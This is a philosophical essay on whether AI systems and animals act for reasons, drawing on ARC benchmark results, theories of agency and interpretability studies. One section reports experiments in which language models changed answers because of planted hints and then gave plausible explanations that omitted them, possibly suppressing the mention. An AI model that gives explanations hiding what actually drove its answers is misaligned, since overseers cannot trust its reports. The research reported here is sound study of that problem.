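Wong doubted that ChatGPT was intelligent or an agent partly because of its results on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simpler set, ConceptARC, groups its puzzles around concepts such as "inside and outside". Wong argued that in people, a broad ability such as conversation depends on narrower ones such as abstraction. ChatGPT conversed well but did poorly on these narrower tests, so he doubted that its conversation came from intelligence.

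The journal accepted Wong's paper on 17 December 2024. Three days later, Willison (2024) quoted Chollet's announcement that OpenAI's o3 had scored up to 87.5 per cent on the first version of ARC, where GPT-4o had managed 5 per cent. Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize have since introduced two harder versions. ARC Prize's *Results* and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* give the later scores for OpenAI's models:

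| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | | |
| o3, with heavy computation | December 2024 | 87.5% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | | | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also reach 98.5 per cent on the first version. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

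The third version is the most relevant to having a usable model. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the flagship version of GPT-6, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate trial, it could also run programs, and for a maze game it wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened.

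The scores depend on the set-up. Astra reached 99.9 per cent when the system preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, but only 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Even so, a system has a usable model of an unfamiliar game if it works out the rules, predicts what its moves will do and checks those predictions.

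Wong's doubts based on weak scores therefore no longer apply to the leading models. By his own reasoning, their strong results on narrow tests now count in favour of intelligence, and perhaps of the mental agency that he associates with abstraction and reasoning. But he also worried that we don't know what underlies these systems' abilities, and higher scores do not resolve that worry.

### Right answers from unintended rules

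The best evidence that performance still overstates understanding comes from checking the rules that models give for their answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to solve ConceptARC puzzles and state the rule they had found. On puzzles written out as numbers, o3 got 77 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw pictures. But for about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers, the stated rule was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7 per cent for people.

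In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by their colour numbers, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but ignored the objects' positions, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

A model that relies on such rules should become unreliable as the cases vary. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested models with public weights, and the best solved 63 per cent of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. Someone who had grasped the rule could usually apply it to all ten.

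These results are good evidence against inferring understanding from a score alone, but weaker evidence that the leading models lack understanding. Beger and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Mondorf and colleagues tested open models that are well behind the best systems. The comparison with people is also uneven. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct answers. A person who saw only grids of numbers might also use the numbers, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

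The same studies also contain evidence of understanding that the scores don't capture. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 pictures, it produced the right grid only 29 per cent of the time but stated the intended rule 40 per cent of the time. It seems to have recognised some concepts that it could not apply. Mondorf and colleagues found that their best model's internal activity grouped puzzles by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object. In 73.4 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50, the model's activity on a puzzle was closer to its activity on another that required the same operation than to its activity on one that didn't. The figure was still 71.6 per cent when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. They have not shown that the model uses this grouping to solve puzzles.

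Lucky shortcuts are much easier to rule out in mathematics. AI systems have recently proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a proof-checking program can confirm every step. This is strong evidence that the systems can work out what follows from what in a new problem, which is a large part of having a usable model of a mathematical subject. But the program checks only the form of each step, and nobody thinks it understands the theorem. A follower of Searle can therefore accept every proof and still deny that the system that found it understands what the symbols mean.

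### Whether anything matters to a machine

Some machines now have usable models of how things work. Whether any machine grasps meanings remains open, because it depends on whether training can give a machine's states original intentionality. The argument from reasons depends on the further claim that no machine can see a consideration as favouring an act.

How plausible it is that machines lack understanding depends on what it takes to see something as a reason. On Railton's thin view, it may be enough to represent what an act will bring about and how good that would be, and to choose accordingly. Astra seems to do something like this when it works out the goal of a game and plans moves to reach it. On Hieronymi's more demanding view, an agent must take a consideration to settle what to do. Test scores cannot show whether a model does this. Evidence on whether the reasons it states are the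 ones that affect its choices would be more relevant.

A defender of the machine premise may answer that nothing can matter to a system that has no experiences. Searle later moved toward this view, and in 2010 he described the Chinese room as showing that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1980 argument does not directly support this shift to consciousness. Someone who rejects his link between consciousness and intentionality can hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness. Conversely, a robot might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any language.

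The Chinese room thought experiment makes it tempting to link understanding to experience. Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says, and he notices that the symbols in the room mean nothing to him. His failure to notice any understanding is powerful evidence that there is none if understanding can always be noticed from the inside, but much weaker evidence if understanding can be present without being experienced.

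The machine premise is therefore easiest to defend if "understanding" means consciously grasping why something matters. There is little positive evidence that current machines do this, but so little is known about what consciousness depends on that the premise is still far from proven. Nor does it rule out future machines that could. On this reading, the understanding premise would have to be that only a being that *consciously* grasps why things matter can act for a reason, and neither Davidson's conditions nor Railton's argument establishes that. If the understanding premise instead requires only Railton's thin grasp, it is easier to accept, but some machines that plan probably have that grasp already.

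## Whether planning systems and language models act for reasons

In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024), Patrick Butlin argued that some machines that plan can act for reasons. He built on the weaker claim that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense, whether or not they act for reasons.

### From rewards to reasons

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) approaches minimal agency through Fred Dretske's theory that actions come from learning. For example, a bird might learn to eat red pellets because they taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck in that state partly because the state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action.

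Butlin objects that the theory also implies that AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, was an agent. After each guess, the training procedure supplied the correct label and adjusted the network. AlexNet developed internal states that corresponded to pictures of pandas and learned to answer "panda" when in those states. Yet it pursued no goal, and performing a function is not enough to make it an agent, since a heart also performs one.

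According to Butlin, AlexNet falls short because its answers make no difference to which picture comes next. What a reinforcement learner does changes the situation it will face, and the feedback tells it only how much reward an act brought, not which act was correct. To do well, it has to learn that some acts are worth performing for what they make possible later. Suppose that picking up a key in a video game earns nothing, but a player with the key can open a chest worth 10 points. To learn this, a model-free learner has to count the value of the new situation in its prediction error, which becomes:

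R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward and Q(s, a) is the stored value of the act. The added term is Q(s′, a′), the stored value of the best act in the new situation, multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the learner values opening the chest at 10 and picking up the key at 0, and γ is 0.9, then picking up the key produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The stored value of picking up the key rises, although picking it up has never earned a reward. Butlin holds that a system is an agent if it can learn in this way to do things for their later effects.

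Such a learner need not represent what those effects are. It may store only values for its acts, like the rats that kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. Butlin's claim about reasons therefore covers only learners that use model-based control. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung quotes Butlin's argument that these learners represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". A model-based learner represents that the key opens the chest and that the chest is worth 10 points. If it learns that the chest is empty, it no longer values the key.

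### Whose goal and whose reason

One might reply that the reasons belong to whoever chose the goal. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) point out that it can be up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, but it is not up to a Mars rover whether or how to explore. They think people ultimately prescribe what such machines do. To be an agent, a machine would have to act in ways that reflect its own learning and experience.

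This is convincing about a rover that follows instructions from Earth, but less so about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules and the aim of winning. Chai and Railton describe how it then developed its own evaluative model of the game and made entirely new moves. The designers' aim explains why AlphaZero plays to win, but not why it gives up a bishop on a particular move, which they may not have foreseen or understood. This makes it unlike Davidson's heat-seeking missile. AlphaZero's play also comes from its own history of games, which is close to what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil ask for. They could answer that it still cannot decide to do anything except try to win. That limits its autonomy, but a person who can't help wanting to win can still give up a bishop for a reason.

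Dung raises the more serious objection that Butlin has described only a sophisticated kind of control. Parts of people do similar calculations. When a woman reaches for a cup, her motor system may select a path for her hand by predicting where different commands would take it. She has a reason to reach for the cup, but none for bending her elbow at the exact angle she does. Dung concludes that reasons must involve states of the whole agent, which we can call beliefs.

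Dung adopts Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account of belief, which requires information to be separable from motivation, so that the same information can serve different goals. AlphaZero meets this condition only in part. If its goal were changed to getting its king across the board as fast as possible, its knowledge of the rules would still help, but its learned evaluations would not, because they concern only winning. Dung thinks that some planning systems might have beliefs in this sense. But he adds that for a belief to be the system's own reason, the system may also have to represent it *as* a reason, reflect on it, and endorse or reject it.

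Dung proposes that beliefs and this ability to reflect are together *sufficient* for acting for reasons, but leaves open whether they are necessary. His account therefore does not exclude planning programs that cannot reflect. The motor system example supports only part of his proposal. It shows that a calculation inside an agent need not be the agent's reason, but AlphaZero's search is not a subsystem of a larger player with its own reasons. The example also does not show that such a player would have to reflect.

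Engineers can also build a planner that keeps beliefs and preferences separate. *Active Inference* describes a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze, where one arm leads to cheese and the other to a shock. The animal can pick an arm at once or look at a cue first. The program uses a set of probabilities to represent where the cheese might be, separately represents what it prefers to observe, and uses both to select moves. An observer can then explain a trip to the cue by the preference for cheese and the uncertainty about where it was. The paper presents this chain from beliefs and preferences to action as a way of meeting Davidson's standard, and the chain does have the structure of a primary reason. But the program's probabilities are not beliefs just because they are called beliefs, and a program that represents only a small maze has almost none of the network of other beliefs that Davidson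 thought any belief needs.

### The case for beliefs and desires in language agents

Language models have a much wider network of information than planning systems, and they can work towards a new goal as soon as someone describes it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that *language agents* have beliefs and desires. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with records, in ordinary English, of its observations, plans and goals.

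Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. One inhabitant's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal and a summary of important memories to the language model, which wrote a plan for the day. The inhabitant then invited the others, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into the plan.

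Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask what the main theories of belief and desire imply about such a system:

| Theory | What belief and desire require | Do language agents have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism (Robert Stalnaker, Ruth Barcan Marcus) | Tendencies to act in ways that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Daniel Dennett) | Behaviour that makes sense as rational in the light of the beliefs and desires | Yes |
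| Wide dispositionalism (Eric Schwitzgebel) | The same tendencies, and also tendencies to have certain experiences | Borderline, if they are not conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | A tendency to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be the case | No desires, if they are not conscious |
| Representationalism (Jerry Fodor) | Internal states that are about something and cause behaviour roughly as common sense expects | Yes |
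| Psychofunctionalism | States that play the roles that psychologists find in human minds | Perhaps not |

The result for representationalism looks the most secure, because anyone can open the file and read what the agent has seen and what it wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agent's language of thought is English. But a shopping list also represents things, such as milk, and affects what the shopper buys. Searle would say that the sentences in the file, like the words on the list, have only derived intentionality. To answer him, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would have to show that the language model understands the sentences it reads.

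Davidson is also hard to place in the table. He thought that an interpreter who knew all the relevant facts could learn all there is to know about what someone believes, but he counted the person's past dealings with things in a shared world among those facts. The inhabitants of Smallville encounter their town only through descriptions of it, so on his version of interpretationism the party planner may have no beliefs.

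The survey shows that people who deny that language agents have beliefs and desires need a fairly demanding theory, for example one on which desire requires feeling, but it does not establish that they are wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that most theories don't tie belief or desire to consciousness. They are more doubtful about language models that are not part of a language agent, because it is unclear whether these have stable enough desires to count as agents.

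### What behaviour can show

Dennett approached the question through how we explain things. If we take the *physical stance* towards a chess computer, we predict its next state from the currents in its circuits. If we take the *design stance*, we predict that it will do what its programmers built it to do. If we take the *intentional stance*, we assume that it wants to protect its queen and sees the threat, and predict that it will move the queen. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. He did not think this makes agency a matter of opinion. In Wong's retelling, a Martian who could calculate the movement of every particle would still miss real patterns in what people do if it ignored what they believe and want.

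Wong calls this a *behavioural* approach to agency and compares it to the work of a biologist who watches an unfamiliar species in the field. Someone taking an *architectural* approach works more like a physiologist, starting from clear cases of agents, finding out what internal organisation lets them act, and looking for that organisation in other systems. Davidson's and Railton's accounts are architectural. Shea's *Representation and Agency* draws a similar distinction between accounts based purely on behaviour and accounts that require internal representations.

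Wong finds neither approach sufficient. Architectural accounts can be too narrow, because they tend to be based on brains and human reasoning, and other kinds of organisation might support agency too. Behavioural accounts make it too easy to count as an agent. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and most viewers described the shapes as characters who chased and fought one another. Dennett's criterion is stricter than such impressions. But Wong argues that even if a system met strict behavioural criteria, we would stop calling it an agent if we discovered that nothing in its architecture could plausibly support agency.

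Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment supports Wong. Block imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation up to a certain length and build a machine that looks up its next reply in the list. The machine would converse like a person, but once we know how it produces its replies, we have no reason to think that it works out what to say, because the programmers did that in advance.

Wong suggests that language models, unlike lookup tables, may get some of the missing support from their training. Developers first train them to predict text and later use reinforcement learning, which he says would appear to show that they have goals of their own in some sense. By Butlin's criterion, a model learning to predict text is like AlexNet, because the training text supplies the correct next word and the model's guess does not affect what comes next. When developers later reward a model for finishing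 a long task, such as repairing a program, each step changes what the model has to deal with afterwards. By the same criterion, this later training could turn a system that was not an agent into one.

Christian List, in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats Dennett's criterion as evidence of agency, not as its definition. If we can explain a system well only by attributing beliefs and desires to it, that is evidence that it is an agent. A driving licence is similarly evidence that someone can drive, but it is not what makes them able to. On this reading, Block's machine is not a paradox, because evidence about how it works can outweigh the evidence from its conversation.

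List also offers a test of whether a system's mental states control what it does. Suppose he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention made the difference if he would not have raised his arm without it and would have raised it in similar circumstances with it. The exact pattern of neural activity did not make the difference in this sense, because he would still have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired differently. Researchers could try the same test in Smallville by deleting the party from the planner's goals and seeing whether the invitations stop.

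### Inconsistent answers and role-play

People who doubt that language models have beliefs often point out that the models' answers are inconsistent. A traveller who asks a model whether a ticket is refundable may get a yes with one wording and a no with another. If the model believes either answer, it is hard to tell which.

List answers with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for good predictions, but representing the world accurately may help it predict, just as accurate beliefs about the route help someone travel from Prague to Toronto. A model could therefore develop beliefs even though its training never rewards truth itself, and whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

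The argument shows that models could have beliefs, but it does not answer the objection that they are inconsistent. Shea argues that accounts of agency based on internal representations should also require mechanisms that promote coherence. People are inconsistent too, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs, but a model whose answer about the ticket changes with every rewording has no settled view of it, and so no belief that could be part of a primary reason for buying it. Since coherence comes in degrees and varies by subject, the objection is stronger against some attributions of belief than others.

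The other common objection is that a language model only plays a part. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a model playing twenty questions. It outputs a statement that it has thought of an object, answers the questions and finally names something that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. It apparently never had a particular object in mind and was playing the role of someone who did. A model that plays a helpful travel agent may have no reason to find a cheap fare, just as an actor who plays Othello has no reason to kill Desdemona.

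Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a similar problem about a novelist who works out in detail what her characters would do. If beliefs and desires are just states that play certain roles, her characters seem to have them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a marionette has no mental states, however lifelike its behaviour, because the puppeteer's mental states *about each movement* explain that movement. They suggest that nothing whose behaviour always has such an explanation has mental states, including characters in novels and, they think, companies such as Microsoft.

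This reply raises a problem about the characters that language models play. If the model in Smallville works out what a party planner would do, it is in the novelist's position, and the planner has no beliefs. But then the model has beliefs about the planner, so a machine has mental states. If the model has no mental states, it is not in the novelist's position, and the reply gives us no grounds for denying that the planner has beliefs. So the objection from role-play cannot show by itself that no machine has beliefs. The objection is more effective against desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the model alone has stable desires, and a model with beliefs but no desires would have no primary reasons.

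A model cannot handle demanding requests unless it can track what users want and why. *Against Coercion* asks why a system that responds to other people's reasons could not also respond to its own. But a model could track someone's reasons without sharing them, just as a detective can work out why a thief took a painting without having any reason to take it herself. The model would also need a goal that made the traveller's wish for a low fare a reason for it to find one. Training it to be helpful might give it such a goal.

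### Which reason did the system act on?

Even if a language agent has beliefs and desires, it may not act on the ones that would make its behaviour look sensible. Davidson's causal test applies here as it does to people. The man who exercised because a friend asked him to also wanted to lose weight, so he *had* that reason to exercise but did not *act on* it. He might still sincerely tell his doctor that he exercised to lose weight, in which case he would not *know* the reason he acted on.

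We can often rerun a program with one consideration removed, whereas we can't rerun the man's life without his friend's request. Suppose booking software picks a flight that is cheap and also earns the software's owner a commission. If it picks another flight once the commission is gone, the low fare alone was not enough to make it choose the first one. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention formally and use the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learners and language models from their behaviour. Roughly, they ask what the system would do if a certain outcome were guaranteed anyway. If the software stopped favouring the flight once its owner was sure to receive the commission whatever it booked, that would suggest that it had picked the flight to earn the commission.

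### Hints that models use without mentioning

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used a similar method to check the reasons that language models give. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, they suggested in the question that a particular option was right. These changes made the models choose the favoured option more often and lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers reviewed mentioned the feature that had biased the model.

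Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The models' working tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

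Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it in anywhere from 39.7 per cent of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency. These figures are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. All these models are also now behind the best systems. Still, the wide range suggests that language models do not inevitably leave out the hints.

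These experiments are good evidence about what the models' answers depended on, but weaker evidence that the models acted on the hints *as reasons*. A professor's opinion counts in favour of an answer, so it could be a model's reason for choosing that answer. But the opinion might also affect the model's choice as nerves affected Davidson's climber, without the model treating it as support for the answer. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by varying how reliable the hint is. If a model relied on an expert's opinion but ignored the same opinion from someone it had been told was always wrong, it would be responding to the hint's value as evidence.

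A model may also know that it used a hint even if it doesn't mention it. By counting keywords, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the working acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it, though final answers may also omit much of the working simply because they are shorter. Young also reports a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. It seems unlikely that the model could detect only the harmful hints.

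People also give wrong accounts of why they do things. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings on a table. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

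The comparison between the shoppers and the models is imperfect. Being on the right does not count in favour of a pair of stockings, so the shoppers were wrong about a reason *why* they chose it, but perhaps not about the reason *for which* they did. A model that relies on a professor's opinion and then gives a different argument is more like Davidson's poisoner, who acts for a reason even if he is wrong about which one. A model that explains its answer falsely may therefore still have had a reason for it, but we should not rely on the explanation to find out what that reason was.

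### Planned rhymes and disowned words

Researchers can also look for the operative reason inside a model. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and it ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". Across 25 poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

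The planned word passes List's test, since changing it changed the whole line systematically. The experiment also complicates Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing. Picking words at random according to their probabilities is not a choice, as he says, but the model had prepared for its last word before it wrote the first, so the line was not just a series of separate draws. In twenty questions, by contrast, the model seems not to have settled on a particular object, so whether a model has a plan may depend on the task.

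Keshet also says that a model's outputs are not its own commitments, and the experiment gives this claim some support. "Green" does not rhyme with "grab it". If the model had a settled desire to rhyme, we might expect it to replace the inserted word with a better one, but it usually wrote a line that led to "green". This is not decisive, because the intervention may have bypassed whatever would normally check the plan. Still, it is clearer that the model acted on a plan than that the plan served a desire.

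The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it had added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Unlike leaving out a hint, this wrong description is good evidence that the model did not know how it had reached its answer. It had apparently learned how to explain addition from people's writing, and had learned how to add separately.

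In a later paper, "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025), Lindsey tested whether models can recognise their own words. He gave a model a sentence about a crooked painting, asked what word came to mind and filled in "bread" as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted a representation of bread into the model's activity at an earlier point in the conversation, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for saying it.

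The text of the conversation was the same both times, so the model's verdict must have depended partly on its own earlier activity and not just on how odd the word looked. That is some evidence that a model can know what it meant to say. The model seems to check a record of what it was doing, however, so this is not the knowledge without observation that Anscombe describes. The ability is unreliable. In another of Lindsey's tests, the best results came from Claude Opus 4.1, which noticed an inserted thought only about 20 per cent of the time.

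People do not always pass this kind of test either. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning earrings or a smile that only the rejected face had. Presumably they had still chosen the original face for some reason. If acting for a reason required reliably recognising that reason afterwards, many of these people would fail along with the models.

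## Actions done without a reason by people and animals

A woman reading a novel notices that she has been running her tongue along the backs of her teeth. She was not looking for a scrap of food, and she had not known until then that her tongue was moving. Unlike the people who defended the wrong photograph, she seems to have had no reason at all. If moving her tongue was still something she did, and not just something that happened, the reasons premise is false.

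### The idle tongue

Brian O'Shaughnessy, in *The Will*, calls movements like this *sub-intentional acts*. He counts them as acts because the reader finds that she has been doing something, moving her tongue, whereas a racing heart would be something happening to her. But she did not intend to move her tongue, or to do anything else by moving it. The act is therefore not intentional under any description, which conflicts with Davidson's view that every action is intentional under at least one.

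Davidson could look for a suitable desire, such as a wish to relieve restlessness, but that would not help him much, because he also requires an agent to know, under some description, what she is doing. The man making carbon copies at least knew he was writing, but the reader did not know she was doing anything with her tongue. Davidson would do better to deny that the movement was an action and class it with breathing.

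The reader can stop her tongue as soon as she notices it moving, but this does not make the movement an action, just as being able to hold her breath does not make her breathing an action. Her impression that she was already moving her tongue herself is also unreliable, because she may have taken control of it only when she noticed it, and she cannot remember what the movement was like before. The example is therefore weak evidence against the reasons premise, although Davidson has no proof that the movement was not an action.

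### The photograph

Rosalind Hursthouse's examples are harder for Davidson, because the people in them know what they are doing. In "Arational Actions" (1991), Jane gouges holes in a picture of Joan, whom she hates. Other people rumple a lover's hair, kick a door in anger or cover their faces in the dark out of shame. According to Scarantino and Nielsen's *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015), Hursthouse thinks that in most such cases the person acts intentionally but not for a reason, and would not have acted without being in the grip of an emotion.

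Hursthouse grants that Jane wants to gouge the holes, but Jane lacks the other half of a primary reason, a belief that gouging them will achieve something she values. She might do it to express her hatred or for enjoyment, but Hursthouse argues that people often do such things with neither aim. In her view, ordinary emotional actions involve both the desire and the belief. Someone who runs from a bull in fear, for example, wants to stay alive and believes that running will help.

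Michael Smith replied in 1998 that the missing belief is easy to supply. Jane wants to gouge holes in the picture and believes she can do so by doing just what she is doing. Smith admits that this explains very little until we add that she hates Joan. Peter Goldie thought that even her hatred does not make a desire to damage a *picture* intelligible. On his account, Jane wants to scratch out Joan's own eyes, is too civilised to do it, and imagines doing it instead. Scarantino and Nielsen object that she could imagine this and leave the picture alone. Goldie concedes that his account does not fit someone who kicks a table.

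Scarantino and Nielsen raise two objections to Smith's kind of reply. In the first, a widower rolls around in his dead wife's clothes out of grief. Another man might do the same only because he has a fetish for the clothes. Smith would attribute the same desire and belief to both men, so that desire and belief cannot be what makes the widower's act an act of grief. That is true, but the reasons premise is only about what makes something an *action*, and Smith can let the widower's grief explain the rest. In the second, a man shoots a dog that attacked his daughter and goes on shooting long after it is dead. If he were acting on a desire to kill the dog, he would stop. But Smith could say that by then the man simply wants to keep shooting.

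Smith's reply is hard to refute, but it saves the reasons premise by setting a low bar for what counts as a reason. Like Davidson's man with a yen to drink paint, Jane may see nothing worthwhile in what she is doing. The understanding premise was plausible because seeing that something favours an act seems to involve grasping why it matters. If Jane's bare want is enough for a reason, someone can act for a reason without grasping this. Smith's reply therefore defends line 2 of the argument from reasons in a way that weakens line 3.

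Jane still has some understanding, however. She attacks the picture because it is a picture of Joan, so she must understand that it is one. She can also act for reasons on other occasions. To show that an agent need not be *able* to act for reasons, we need a simpler creature.

### Frankfurt's spider

Harry Frankfurt offered one in "The Problem of Action" (1978). When a spider walks across the ground, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the movement merely happens to the spider. Frankfurt thinks that this is the same contrast as the one between a person's raising her arm and its merely going up. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* sets out his reasoning in steps, which come to this:

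1. What a spider does contrasts with what merely happens to it.
2. People's behaviour shows the very same contrast.
3. A spider neither intends anything nor deliberates.
4. Therefore intentions do not explain the contrast, even in people.

If spiders have no reasons either, the same argument shows that reasons do not explain it.

One reply is that spiders do have intentions. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* stalk other spiders and will take a long detour to reach them, even when they lose sight of the prey on the way. *Don’t Spiders Have Intentions?* uses *Portia* to raise this objection, but also quotes Denis Buehler's view that spiders very likely lack conceptual intentions. The reply would not help Davidson much, because he would have to attribute intentions to a creature without language. Frankfurt could also respond by using a less capable spider as his example.

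A more promising response is to deny that the two contrasts are the same. We can contrast a robot vacuum cleaner's turn at the table leg with its trip to the kitchen without treating the vacuum cleaner as an agent, and the walking spider may differ from the spider on strings in the same way. The comparison with the spider on strings therefore doesn't settle whether the walking spider is an agent. Frankfurt also has to say what the spider and the person have in common that makes them both agents.

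### Movement under the agent's guidance

Frankfurt argues that an action is a movement that the agent *guides* while it is going on. He thinks causal theories are wrong to define action by the desire and belief that came before the movement, since both could vanish at the moment the agent begins to act. In his view, this is why these theories face cases like Davidson's climber, whose desire and belief cause his hands to loosen without his guiding them.

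Frankfurt first has to explain what it is for anything to guide behaviour. He calls behaviour *purposive* when something would correct it if other forces interfered, and when what explains the interference doesn't also explain the correction. Suppose a gust of wind shakes a web as a spider crosses it, and the spider shifts its footing and carries on. The wind explains why the web swayed, but something in the spider explains why it moved its feet as it did.

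On Frankfurt's account, an agent can guide a movement without correcting it. A driver coasting downhill may be so satisfied with the car's speed and direction that he never touches the controls. The car still moves under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci (2013) points out in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that this matters because, if guiding a movement were always a further action, Frankfurt would be explaining action in terms of action.

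Frankfurt also has to explain when the guidance belongs to the *agent*. A person's pupils widen as the light fades and narrow as it returns. This is purposive, since it compensates for changes in the light, but a mechanism inside the person guides it, so it is not something she does. The idle tongue is hard to classify because, even if it follows the curve of the teeth and works its way round a chipped one, either the reader or a mechanism could be guiding it.

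Frankfurt describes this second task more clearly than he carries it out. Complicated guidance does not always belong to the agent. *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (Aguilar 2020) mentions anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand appears to guide complex actions that the patient disowns. The patient can tell us that the hand is acting without her, but we cannot ask a spider whether it or some mechanism inside it is moving its legs.

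Causal theorists can answer Frankfurt's complaint about time by saying, as Alfred Mele does, that an intention starts a movement and then sustains and monitors it until it is finished. Aguilar finds the usual versions of this answer inadequate but is optimistic that some causal account of guidance will succeed. This seems right for people, since a cause can operate throughout a movement. But an account that relies on intentions cannot explain how a spider without intentions guides its legs.

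Other philosophers have used guidance to explain habitual and automatic actions without treating mental states as their causes. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that these accounts have their own problems, and that Anscombe's approach can account for such actions. That would help with a person who changes gear without thinking about it, but not with the spider, which cannot be asked Anscombe's question "Why?".

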